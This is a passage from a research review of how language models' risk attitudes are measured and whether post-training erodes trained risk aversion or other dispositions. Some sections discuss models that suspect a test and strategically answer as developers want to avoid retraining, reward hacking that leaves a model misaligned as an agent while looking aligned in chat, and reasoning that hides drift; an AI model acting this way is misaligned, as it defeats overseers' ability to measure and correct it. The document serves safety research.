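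Errors can also look like caution. In one test, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8. One sampled response stated 95% confidence but declined to answer because the possible loss outweighed the gain, even though answering would have earned 0.55 points on average. A risk-averse agent could decline for the same reason, so a developer should also include choices with an undisputed answer, such as one between a sure $40 and a sure $50, to estimate how often the model errs.

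Option order can produce apparent risk aversion by itself. Suppose a risk-neutral model has a decisiveness of 0.20 per dollar and adds 2 to the log-odds of whichever option comes first. If the sure amount always comes first, the model's certainty equivalent for the flip for $100 appears to be $40 rather than $50. Reversing the order in half of the questions reveals the bias. Mikaelson and colleagues tested order along with dozens of wording changes. Changing the order didn't move the measured certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, but it moved that of Claude Opus 5 by 0.95 tokens. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent also moved by 1.46 tokens depending on whether all eleven sure amounts appeared together or separately. On a flip for $100, this larger shift would be about $7, enough to hide or imitate modest erosion.

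A model that appears risk-averse may also be playing a role. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) told models to be risk-averse in sealed-bid auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is best in such an auction, whatever one's attitude to risk, yet the instruction increased average underbidding from 2.67 to 4.71. The models seem to have been playing the part of a timid bidder, since risk aversion gave them no reason to bid less.

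### Models that suspect a test

None of these checks detects a model that deliberately gives the answers its developer wants. Suppose a risk-neutral model is offered a choice between $40 and a coin flip for $100. It assigns a 10% chance to the offer being a test, and expects retraining after a wrong answer to cost it the equivalent of $1,000. Taking the $40 gives up an average of $10 if the offer is real, which is 90% likely, so the expected sacrifice is $9. It also avoids an expected loss of $100 from retraining. The model therefore takes the $40, as a CARA agent would.

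If offered a choice between $70 and a coin flip for $100,000, the same model would gamble unless it was at least 98% sure that the offer was a test. But such a large offer gives the model a reason to suspect a test. Tests with small real payments are more believable, but they provide the least evidence about the choices that matter most for safety.

### Self-descriptions

Another approach is to ask the model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two studies that did this. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risk-seeking choices, then asked them to describe their predisposition when choosing between lotteries. The models answered that they were risk-seeking. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to apply random weights to the features of options. The models could report those weights accurately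 without seeing their own choices, and training improved their reports.

Self-descriptions carry some information about learned risk attitudes and are easy to collect before and after training, but they are weak evidence when they conflict with behavior. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) trained models to predict their own tendency to agree with statements, and found that the training also changed the tendency. A developer who trains a model to report its risk attitude more accurately would have to measure the attitude again afterward. A model that answers lottery questions strategically could also describe itself strategically.

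### From lotteries to agentic tasks

Developers worry about the choices a model makes while working on tasks such as running a business or writing code. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that answers about lotteries may not predict whether a model will cheat on a task or evade oversight. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) proposes measuring the gap between the principle a model states and the one that fits its choices in detailed scenarios. This method requires the model to state a principle, so the study excluded Claude, which mostly stayed neutral, from that analysis.

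Agentic tasks also don't state the odds, so a model that makes a cautious choice may be risk-averse or merely pessimistic. For example, a risk-neutral agent that believes a coin has a 38% chance of heads values a flip that pays $100 on heads at $38, just as the CARA agent does with a fair coin. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) deals with this ambiguity by separating what a model believes about a situation from what it decides given that belief. A developer could likewise record the model's estimate of its chance of success before each decision. Capability training will probably change those estimates, so a model that becomes bolder at programming may have become better at it, with no change in its attitude to risk.

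## Measured risk preferences of language models before and after post-training

Most language models show some attitude to risk even when nobody has tried to give them one. It may come from the pretraining text or from post-training, the later training that consists of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on human preferences, and often reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If expected-return training erodes risk aversion, models should become less risk-averse during the reinforcement learning stages. Researchers have measured the risk preferences of dozens of models, but few have compared the same model before and after a single training stage.

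### Alignment training and cautious answers

Early evidence against erosion comes from *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (2024), in which Ouyang, Yun and Zheng first surveyed 30 language models. They asked each model 180 times whether, as an investor, it was risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. They also asked how much of $10 it would invest in an asset with an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it. The models leaned toward risk aversion overall, though some called themselves neutral or risk-loving. The more risk-loving models invested more.

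The researchers then fine-tuned one model, Mistral 7B, on datasets meant to make it harmless, helpful or honest, separately and combined. The original model mostly described itself as risk-neutral. The version trained on all three gave the risk-averse answer 98% of the time. It also invested less and moved money from a stock index fund into Treasury notes. Telling it to be risk-loving did not easily reverse the change. The same team's larger follow-up, *AI as Decision-Maker*, reached a similar conclusion.

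The $10 question is a crude measure of risk preference. The stake is as likely to double as to disappear, so investing doesn't change the expected payoff. Even a slightly risk-averse agent should therefore invest nothing, while a risk-neutral agent should be indifferent between amounts.

Another of Ouyang and colleagues' tests suggests that the fine-tuning changed more than risk attitude. The models read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and scored how much the companies were likely to change their investment. The average score was 0.124 for the original model, 0.050 for the harmless version and 0.001 for the version trained on all three qualities. Training on a single quality made the scores better predictors of actual spending, but after training on all three, the scores alone no longer predicted it. Risk aversion is no reason to predict almost no change, because a forecast isn't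 a gamble. The model may have learned to avoid definite answers, which would also make it look risk-averse in a questionnaire.

In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen compare models at different stages of training. They gave six models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, in which higher scores mean more willingness to take risks. They used three prompts, one plain, one urging boldness and one urging caution. They also fitted utility functions to the models' choices between lotteries.

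| Model | Plain prompt | Bold prompt | Cautious prompt | Choices predicted by best utility function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pre-trained | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 24.9 | 31.4 | 21.5 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pre-trained | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 | 83% |
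| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.8 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 74% |

Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, lowered the plain-prompt score in both families, by about two points for Llama and four for Qwen. It had a larger effect on consistency. The tuned models responded much more strongly to the bold and cautious prompts, and a utility function predicted their choices better. Before instruction tuning, these models had only a loose risk preference that later training could preserve or erode.

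All six plain-prompt scores fall in the test's "average" band, which the paper describes as risk-neutral. But the band is based on the human average, and a score in it indicates some risk aversion. For example, one question offers $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. The last option pays $5,000 on average, twice as much as any other, so a risk-neutral model would choose it and get the highest score.

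The paper groups the distilled Llama and the Qwen mathematics model as "RLHF-aligned", but neither is a good example. The distilled model learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, if the paper uses the name exactly, is the version of Qwen's mathematics model from before reinforcement learning. Their scores are therefore weak evidence about the effects of expected-return training.

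Wang, Li and Chen also tried to change the models' preferences. Showing a model up to 40 sample choices in its prompt did not make its choices match a target utility function, but fine-tuning did. Supervised fine-tuning reached 58–97% agreement on new lotteries, depending on the model and target. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, reached 85–98% and did better in 32 of 36 comparisons. The models learned a strongly risk-seeking target at least as accurately as most of the cautious ones.

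### Low bids without risk aversion

A model can also give a cautious answer because the question is famous. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models what they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads. The prize is $2 for heads on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the average prize, so the average is infinite, but people typically offer only a few dollars. At a sampling temperature of 0.7, 26 of the 28 models gave finite bids, and the median was $10.

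The median model offered $10 for the unlimited game, which looks like risk aversion, since a CARA agent with α = 0.01 would pay about $7. But when the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses, 26 of the 28 models bid about $21, the limited game's exact average prize, even though the limit can only make the game worse. The CARA agent would still pay about $7, because the prizes beyond the 20th toss are too unlikely to matter to it.

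Most of the models were therefore not applying a single risk attitude to both games. They seem to have given the kind of answer people usually give when the average was infinite, and to have calculated the average when they could. Huang and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning often lowered the bids, which agrees with the questionnaire scores, but it left most of these inconsistencies in place.

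### Reasoning models and conversational models

Ge and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of training methods, testing 20 models and 360 people in the United States. They compared both groups with a hypothetical agent that always picks the higher average payoff. Models trained to reason at length, such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with this agent. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat had correlations below 0.5. People had a correlation of 0.14, though the researchers had chosen gambles on which people tend not to pick the higher average payoff.

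Each model answered 324 questions, ten times per question. The questions differed in wording or order, but all of them came from three pairs of gambles. Each pair also had a version in which the amounts were losses.

| Larger prize | Likelier prize | Payoff maximizer takes | CARA agent (α = 0.01) takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | Larger | Likelier |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for sure | Larger | Likelier |
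| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | Likelier | Likelier |

The CARA agent and the payoff maximizer make the same choices on all three loss versions. They differ on only two of the six basic questions, and in one of those the options' average payoffs are just 36 cents apart. Yet the correlation between how often each agent picks the larger, less likely amount is only 0.45 across the six questions. A low correlation with the payoff maximizer could therefore come from consistent risk aversion as well as from erratic choices.

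The fitted parameters suggest that erratic choices explain most of the gap between the reasoning and conversational models. Ge and colleagues fitted a curvature parameter σ, which is 1 for a risk-neutral agent and lower for a risk-averse one. They also fitted decisiveness separately for gains and losses. When the questions stated the odds, σ was between 0.81 and 0.87 for the three leading reasoning models and between 0.79 and 0.93 for four conversational ones. Decisiveness on gains was between 815 and 1,000 (the maximum the fit allowed) for the reasoning models and between 27 and 221 for the conversational models.

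However, the overlap in σ isn't strong evidence that the two kinds of model share a risk attitude, because three pairs of gambles can't determine σ. The fitted σ is 0.87 (mildly risk-averse) for GPT-5.1 and 1.33 (risk-seeking) for Olmo-3-32B-Think. Combined with each model's fitted distortion of probabilities, both values imply the payoff maximizer's choice on all six basic questions. To distinguish between them, a researcher would have to vary the amounts, for example by raising the sure $3,500 until the model switched its choice.

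The gap also depends on how the question presents the odds. When the question gave a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs instead of the probabilities, leading reasoning models changed their choices only moderately, while the conversational models moved much further from payoff maximization. The open reasoning models also changed a lot. This suggests that reasoning training provides, among other things, the ability to work out an average from the information given, and a model may need that ability before its choices reveal any stable preference.

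Open models allow comparisons within a family. On gains with stated odds, decisiveness was 57 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 1,000 for its mathematics version; 56 for Qwen3-30B-Instruct and 726 for its thinking version; and 215 for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and 1,000 for Olmo-3-7B-Think. The value of σ differed little within either Qwen pair. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is the main difference between the two groups. But that training usually combines supervised examples with reinforcement learning, and comparing finished models can't show which matters.

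### Olmo 3 stage by stage

The Allen Institute for AI published intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, so Ge and colleagues could test them after each stage: supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). Each cell in the table gives σ followed by decisiveness on gains.

| Model and question format | After supervised stage | After DPO | After RLVR |
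|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct, stated odds | 0.88; 309 | 0.88; 320 | 0.88; 215 |
| 7B Think, stated odds | 1.27; 1,000 | 1.33; 1,000 | 1.33; 1,000 |
| 32B Think, stated odds | 1.33; 1,000 | 1.33; 1,000 | 1.33; 1,000 |
| 7B Instruct, payoff histories | 2.40; 1.4 | 1.50; 2.9 | 1.25; 4.8 |
| 7B Think, payoff histories | 0.78; 22 | 0.98; 1,000 | 0.73; 1,000 |
| 32B Think, payoff histories | 0.88; 418 | 0.96; 1,000 | 0.95; 1,000 |

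RLVR had no consistent effect. With stated odds, σ didn't change in any of the three models. With payoff histories, it moved toward 1 in the 7B Instruct model, away from 1 in the 7B Think model, and hardly at all in the 32B model. The largest increase in decisiveness came after DPO, from 22 to 1,000 in the 7B Think model with payoff histories. Because neither DPO nor RLVR had a systematic effect, Ge and colleagues suspect that the difference between reasoning and conversational models comes from the supervised stage.

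The Instruct model's supervised training started from the Think model's supervised checkpoint, so we can compare the model before and after one supervised stage. When the odds were stated, that stage lowered decisiveness from 1,000 to 309 on gains and from 509 to 130 on losses, and lowered the fitted σ from 1.27 to 0.88. The model became less like a payoff maximizer, and the RLVR stage that followed did not reverse this.

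These results are evidence against the strong claim that any expected-return training pushes a model toward risk neutrality. They are much weaker evidence about a model that starts out clearly risk-averse. After supervised training, the two Think models already chose almost exactly as a payoff maximizer would when the odds were stated, so RLVR had little room to push them closer to risk neutrality. There was also no checkpoint from before the supervised stage. The reinforcement learning mostly rewarded correct answers, so it may not have included any choice between a safe payment and a gamble with a higher expected payoff.

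### Successive generations of models

Larger changes appear between generations of commercial models. Mikaelson and colleagues used their 20-token gamble, on which a risk-neutral model scores about 9.5, to measure certainty equivalents for 15 OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. Among the full-size models, GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 scored 9.29 and GPT-5.6 scored 9.49, which is essentially risk-neutral. Scaled to the coin flip for $100, GPT-4.1's score is equivalent to $38, the amount the CARA agent with α = 0.01 would accept.

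The smaller models moved toward risk neutrality less steadily. The smallest ones became more risk-averse at first, going from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 with GPT-5.4 nano. The middle size went from 7.23 to a slightly risk-seeking 10.02 with GPT-4.1 mini. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of risk neutrality. The models' built-in extended reasoning was off, so the trend doesn't depend on it.

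Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are steadier and closer to risk-neutral because they more often choose by calculating expected value. GPT-5.6 Sol did so even when the scenario included legal or moral constraints, which it mostly treated as irrelevant to the calculation. This is close to the habit of calculating averages that the erosion argument predicts. But between GPT-4 and GPT-5.6, OpenAI changed the size of its models, their training data and probably every stage of post-training, so the trend can't show which change removed the risk aversion.

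Anthropic's models are an exception. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than the other leading models and more sensitive to the subject of the choice. Claude Opus 5.5 was even more risk-averse and often refused to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues infer that making models larger does not inevitably make them risk-neutral. Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning, so its models are evidence against the idea that heavy reinforcement learning always produces risk neutrality. Reinforcement learning may still have made these models more risk-neutral, while another part of their training had a larger opposite effect. Frequent refusals also make the comparison difficult, because a refusal does not reveal how the model values the gamble.

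In an earlier study, *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with 747 people. Each model completed 30 runs of a task with 90 choices between a sure number of points and an even gamble. The models gambled more often from GPT-4 onward, and GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as people did. GPT-4.1's loss aversion had fallen below the neutral level, and its choices were less noisy than those of the earlier models. However, the fitted risk-aversion parameter did not differ significantly between versions.

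That task instructed models to maximize total points. A model that follows this instruction well should choose the option with the highest average payoff, whatever its own risk preferences, so some of the change may reflect better instruction-following. A higher rate of gambling is also not enough to establish that risk aversion has eroded. Wang and colleagues' models came to gamble more mainly because they gave less weight to losses and had a weaker general bias against gambling.

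### Risk aversion when the average is given

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* gives a reason to doubt that models are risk-averse just because they are bad at calculating averages. Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between pairs of investment portfolios and stated the expected return and standard deviation of each, so a risk-neutral model needed only to pick the larger expected return. The models had to answer with a single token, so they could not reason first. All 12 gave up some expected return for lower risk.

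The researchers described each model's preferences by the score

V = μ − b(μ² + s²),

where μ is the expected return in percent, s is the standard deviation, and b measures risk aversion. The estimates of b ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral-3-8B. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and another has 6% and 10%. With Qwen3-8B's value of b, the scores are 6.9 and 5.6, so the riskier portfolio wins. With Ministral's they are −1.4 and 4.4, so the safer one does. At b = 0, only the expected returns would count.

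Decisiveness varied far more than risk aversion, as it did in Ge and colleagues' experiments. Gemma-4-31B's estimated decisiveness was 38 times Llama-3.1-8B's. Llama's risk aversion, b, was about twice Gemma's, but its choices were so noisy that it would still take the riskier of these two portfolios about 46% of the time, compared with about 69% for Gemma.

Buchanan and Foster's financial setting may have encouraged caution, because financial writers usually treat a high standard deviation as a drawback and a model answering in one token may repeat that judgment. Mikaelson and colleagues used a game played with tokens, where calculating the expected value is the more familiar approach. Buchanan and Foster also left out models in thinking mode. They did not compare training stages, so their results can't show whether post-training created the risk aversion or failed to remove it.

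### Rewards for cautious text

Reinforcement learning on human preferences could make a model more risk-averse about money while raising its expected reward. Suppose a user asks whether to take $40 or flip a coin for $100, and a reward model scores an answer recommending the $40 at 0.8 and one recommending the flip at 0.5. Nobody flips the coin, so neither score depends on luck, and training to maximize expected reward favors the cautious answer.

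In the one-logit model, the gradient toward gambling is −0.3p(1 − p), so expected-return training makes the policy more cautious. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the odds of recommending the flip fall by a factor of exp(3), or about 20. A model that recommended the flip half the time before training would recommend it about 5% of the time afterward.

This would explain why preference training might make a model cautious while reinforcement learning on mathematics does not change its choices. It is a hypothesis, because none of these studies measured how reward models score cautious advice. Raters asked to penalize harmful answers may well mark down a recommendation to gamble, but they may also reward a correct expected-value calculation, which would push the model toward taking the gamble.

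A developer could test the hypothesis without training anything. She could write pairs of answers that differ only in which option they recommend, match them for length and tone, and compare the reward model's scores for them over many gambles. If the cautious answers scored higher, she could then train two copies of the same checkpoint, one with the original reward model and one with that score difference removed, and measure each copy's certainty equivalents and decisiveness. Any difference between the copies larger than the variation between repeated runs would come from the reward for cautious text.

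## Whether trained dispositions survive later training

Nobody had deliberately made the Olmo 3 models cautious before their reinforcement learning. A direct test would be to make a model risk-averse, then train it on expected return and measure its choices between gambles as that training proceeds.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains risk aversion into a language model, or any other kind of agent, and then trains it on expected return. Dhoot and colleagues trained a risk-averse character into four models for 500 steps and measured the result, but didn't train the models further. They mention reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards only as a possible addition in future work. Zhang and colleagues tested whether trained risk aversion extends to higher stakes, not whether it survives further training. The agents in the Tetris and maze experiments were trained in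 the opposite order, on expected return first and CVaR second.

A researcher could test this with much of the material that already exists. Besides their risk-averse characters, Dhoot and colleagues wrote control characters, including the keeper of a small-town mineral collection who has no views on risk. Training one copy of a risk-averse model further on the mineral keeper would show how much any further training disturbs risk aversion. Training a second copy on mathematics problems with pass-or-fail rewards would show what reinforcement learning does when caution doesn't affect the reward, and training a third on gambles scored in dollars would show what it does when caution lowers the reward.

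Until someone does this, the evidence has to come from other dispositions, and most of it involves supervised fine-tuning.

### Pessimism in control tasks

The nearest parallel outside language models comes from agents that learn first from a fixed set of recorded data and then from their own experience. During the first stage, an agent can easily overestimate the returns of actions that the data don't cover, because nothing corrects the mistake. Conservative methods therefore lower these estimates. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) reports that when such an agent starts learning from its own experience, its performance often drops at first, and it has to relearn some of what it knew.

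Suppose action A really returns 40 and action B returns 20, but the conservative agent estimates them at 10 and 5. It correctly prefers A. If it tries B online before correcting its estimate for A, it gets a return of 20, which is higher than 10, and switches to the worse action. It goes back to A only after further experience corrects its estimate for A too. Cal-QL prevents this by keeping the estimates at or above the value of a reference policy, usually the one that collected the data. If that policy earned 30 on average, the estimate for A stays at 30 or more, so a return of 20 from B doesn't make the agent switch.

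The kind of caution that this reward-maximizing training removes is a set of low estimates, which experience shows to be wrong. A CARA agent that declines a fair coin flip for $100 already knows the odds, so watching more flips gives it no reason to change. A closer parallel is a model that declines gambles only because it underestimates its chances.

### Later training that opposes the disposition

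In a Forethought report, Thornley and MacAskill suggest fine-tuning models on documents that describe AIs as risk-averse. Developers can do this kind of training between pretraining and fine-tuning, in a stage called midtraining. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examines how well the resulting dispositions hold up.

Researchers invented a job in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, which ranks crews by rules such as who has had the fewest voyages that year and never mentions price. Others read about dispatchers who maximize profit by hiring the cheapest crew. All the models then trained on 8,192 example assignments. When the charter and the profit motive favored the same crew in every example, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, kept following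 the approach it had read about. On new cases where the two motives conflicted, the version that had read about the charter chose the charter's crew 90% of the time.

The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favor profit over the charter. The charter version now chose the charter's crew only 13% of the time. Fewer than 100,000 tokens of conflicting examples had outweighed 190 million tokens of midtraining. Increasing the midtraining to a billion tokens raised this only to 17%.

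The result is less surprising than the 2% figure makes it seem, because the other 98% of the examples fit both motives and gave the model no reason to prefer either. All of the evidence about which motive to follow came from the remaining 164 examples. Capability training could work similarly if attitudes to risk make no difference on most tasks and a few tasks reward gambling.

The same effect could also help a developer preserve caution. A control model that had read neither kind of document chose the charter's crew 37% of the time after training on only ambiguous examples, and 77% when 2% of the examples favored the charter instead. So mixing a small share of lotteries that reward risk aversion into later training might do a lot to maintain that caution. But opposing examples would still counteract those lotteries. When Baines and colleagues used 10% charter, 10% profit and 80% ambiguous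 examples, both midtrained motives weakened.

The models that scored 13% and 90% were separate copies of the same midtrained model, so this experiment, unlike the missing one, did not retrain a model that had already learned the task. Before any practice at the task, the midtrained model chose the charter's crew in 33% of cases and often gave no readable answer. The experiment shows that a few examples can determine which motive a model acts on when it first learns a task. An established habit of declining gambles might be harder to change.

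On average, the charter's crew cost about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest one. After purely ambiguous training, the charter version kept choosing the charter's crew even when the researchers raised its price. After training with the 2% of profit examples, it chose that crew much less often as the price rose. If risk aversion erodes in the same way, the change may be easy to miss in gambles where declining gives up little expected return, so a developer should test gambles where that loss ranges from small to large.

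Baines and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Li and colleagues, who had reported that midtraining on a specification of good behavior protects a model against later examples that contradict it. The disposition was avoiding harmful actions as an agent, and the later training used about 10,000 examples. With Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of misaligned actions was 6% when all the examples followed the specification, 31% when 2% of them contradicted it, and 67% when 20% did, which was the rate for the original instruction-tuned model. Without midtraining, the rate was already 65% when 2% of the examples contradicted the specification. The midtrained model behaved better at every proportion tested, so midtraining reduced the effect of the contradictory examples but did not prevent it. Qwen3-32B was more resistant and returned to its original rate only when 80% of the examples contradicted the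 specification.

### Later training that is indifferent

Later training can weaken a disposition without opposing it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites two examples. Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning on entirely benign data can erode a model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Nghiem and colleagues found that long fine-tuning on benign instructions made models less resistant to sycophancy. Neither disposition is much like risk aversion over money, but the findings suggest that a developer can't assume training on harmless, unrelated tasks will leave a trained disposition unchanged.

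The clearest measurements of this effect come from Baines and colleagues' second setting, a fictional programming language called Python 4. Midtraining documents described all of its rules. Later fine-tuning used programs that needed four of the rules and gave no practice in four others. The table shows how often models followed each set of rules in test problems designed to call for them.

| Model and rules | Before fine-tuning | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
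|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B, practiced rules | 16% | 81% | 83% |
| Gemma 12B, unpracticed rules | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma 31B, practiced rules | 39% | 91% | 88% |
| Gemma 31B, unpracticed rules | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, practiced rules | 76% | 90% | 91% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, unpracticed rules | 75% | 68% | 50% |

The more the models trained, the less they used the unpracticed rules, although the training examples didn't contradict those rules. The largest model, which had also read the most documents, retained the most. Some of this decline may be a change of habit rather than forgetting. In a separate set of coding problems, models usually worked around the unpracticed rules, for example by multiplying matrices with nested lists instead of the language's own operator. A change of habit would still erode risk aversion, since a model that still knows the CARA formula but no longer uses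 it doesn't make risk-averse choices.

Training on part of a disposition only partly preserves the rest. The dispatcher's charter has seven clauses that can decide a choice. When fine-tuning demonstrated five of them, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time if midtraining had covered them and 19% if it hadn't. For Gemma 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. A developer who keeps training risk aversion on one kind of lottery during capability training may therefore preserve it well for that kind but poorly for others.

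All of these cases used supervised examples. In one experiment, reinforcement learning did more damage when the model answered without reasoning first, even though Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on pass-or-fail tasks tends to stay close to its starting policy. Baines and colleagues trained Gemma-4-26B on the dispatching task, rewarding only assignments on which charter and profit agreed. Without reasoning, the charter version was then only 8 percentage points more likely than a control to choose the charter's crew, less than half of its lead after supervised training on the same kind of task. Both versions now usually chose the cheapest crew. The reward didn't favor profit, but picking the lowest price is an easier rule to learn than ranking crews by seven clauses, which may explain the change.

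Erosion is too strong a word for this, because the charter version had no firm habit to lose. Before the reinforcement learning, it chose the charter's crew 26% of the time and the cheapest one 32% of the time. The version that reasoned before answering is a better comparison, because it initially followed the charter moderately more than the control did. This advantage shrank slightly over 256 steps. The model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

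In the Python 4 setting, by contrast, reinforcement learning increased the use of unpracticed rules. A reasoning model went from rarely using them to using them about 20% of the time, while its use of practiced rules rose above 70%. The reward may have somewhat favored following Python 4's rules, because the model could run its programs, and old Python habits, such as writing −1 to get the last item of a list, give wrong results in Python 4.

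These are the closest available tests of how reward-maximizing training affects an existing disposition when the reward doesn't oppose it. The disposition weakened slightly in one test and strengthened in the other, but each result comes from a single training run.

### Teaching a disposition early or late

Thornley and MacAskill want to instil risk aversion early, before a model can scheme, which leaves more capability training afterwards. That later training would matter less if dispositions learned early were especially durable.

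The most encouraging evidence comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied what the training text said about AI. In one version, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents in which AIs behave well when the stakes are high. The models then had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in various scenarios. The standard model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. On questions that had no matching documents, the rates were 40% and 6%.

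Both models then went through identical post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behavior, the standard model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the other model 9%, so the disposition survived a lot of later training. But that training included no reinforcement learning, and its more than 170,000 safety examples mostly concerned misuse and toxic text. It put little pressure on power-seeking and deception, which the test measured, and any pressure it did apply probably favored the disposition.

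A bad disposition did not persist. A third model, whose extra documents described misaligned AIs, chose the misaligned action 51% of the time before post-training, but less often than the standard model afterwards. The simplest explanation is that post-training worked against this disposition. Another, which Tice and colleagues suggest, is that a model trained on a lot of text about bad behavior represents that behavior more clearly, making it easier for later training to suppress.

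Teaching the good disposition from the beginning had only a limited advantage. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining. They also cite Ji and colleagues, who found that models trained further tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining. If that applies to risk attitudes, caution learned from the pretraining text would tend to last longer than caution a developer added afterwards.

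Studies conflict on whether midtrained values last through reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues cite an Anthropic study by Kutasov and colleagues in which the benefits of training on documents about the model's constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning. They also cite an OpenAI study by Korbak, Raymond and colleagues in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during training for reasoning. The two companies' training differs in too many ways to say why their results differ.

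None of these experiments compares a model taught a disposition before reinforcement learning with a copy taught the same disposition afterward. That comparison would show what a developer gives up by instilling risk aversion early. A developer who taught it early and rehearsed it throughout reinforcement learning would not have to choose between the two, but the rehearsal would use some training steps.

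### Detecting drift

A small change in a model's risk attitude is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in its answers. If a model has a 90% chance of making the cautious choice on each of 200 questions, the share of cautious choices will typically differ by about 3 percentage points between two runs of the unchanged model. If it instead always makes the cautious choice on 180 questions and always gambles on the other 20, the two runs will agree exactly.

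Kaplan's instrument measures this variation before looking for drift. It compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and then tests models given known amounts of drift to see how small a change it can detect. When it finds no change, it reports how large a change it could have missed. In his tests it reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the tested model rather than the AI judge that scored the answers, so asking more questions helped more than using a better judge would have. A similar test of risk aversion would hardly need a judge, because a program can check whether a model took the $40.

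Kaplan applied the instrument to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B after fine-tuning them on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The questions covered harmful requests, acceptance of human oversight, and self-interest, meaning whether the model declines resources and access that its task doesn't require. Training on harmful advice shifted the models far more than training on correct advice did. The models changed mostly in self-interest and compliance with harmful requests. In an earlier trial, an overall score across seven dispositions had missed this change. A general safety score could likewise stay constant while risk aversion declined.

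Reasoning before answering can also hide drift. Qwen's answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice until three-quarters of its training examples were harmful, although measurements of its internal activations shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. When Kaplan turned off its reasoning, its answers shifted steadily too. A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, and replacing them with meaningless filler text still seemed to hide some of it.

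A risk-averse model might likewise still reason its way to the cautious choice when given time, even after its quick answers have become bolder. Dhoot and colleagues ran their risk tests with extended reasoning turned off. A developer looking for erosion would need to test with it both on and off.

Conversation is an even less reliable guide. The two charter versions that chose the charter's crew 90% and 13% of the time were nearly identical in how well they knew the charter, how readily they recited it, and how often they said they preferred following rules to making money. Kaplan also describes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat on its rewards during reinforcement learning and became more broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat prompts made it look aligned in chat, but it remained misaligned when working as an agent. Similarly, a model could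 keep declining the coin flip in a questionnaire after it had started gambling in the simulated businesses where it trained.

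## Whether trained risk aversion extends to higher stakes and new settings

Risk aversion that survives later training is still of little use if the model applies it only to the kind of gamble it trained on. A developer can afford to offer a model a choice between $40 and a coin flip for $100, but can't safely offer it a real opportunity to take over the world. The model's response to such an opportunity will depend on what it learned from much smaller choices.

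### Training on $100 and testing on astronomical prizes

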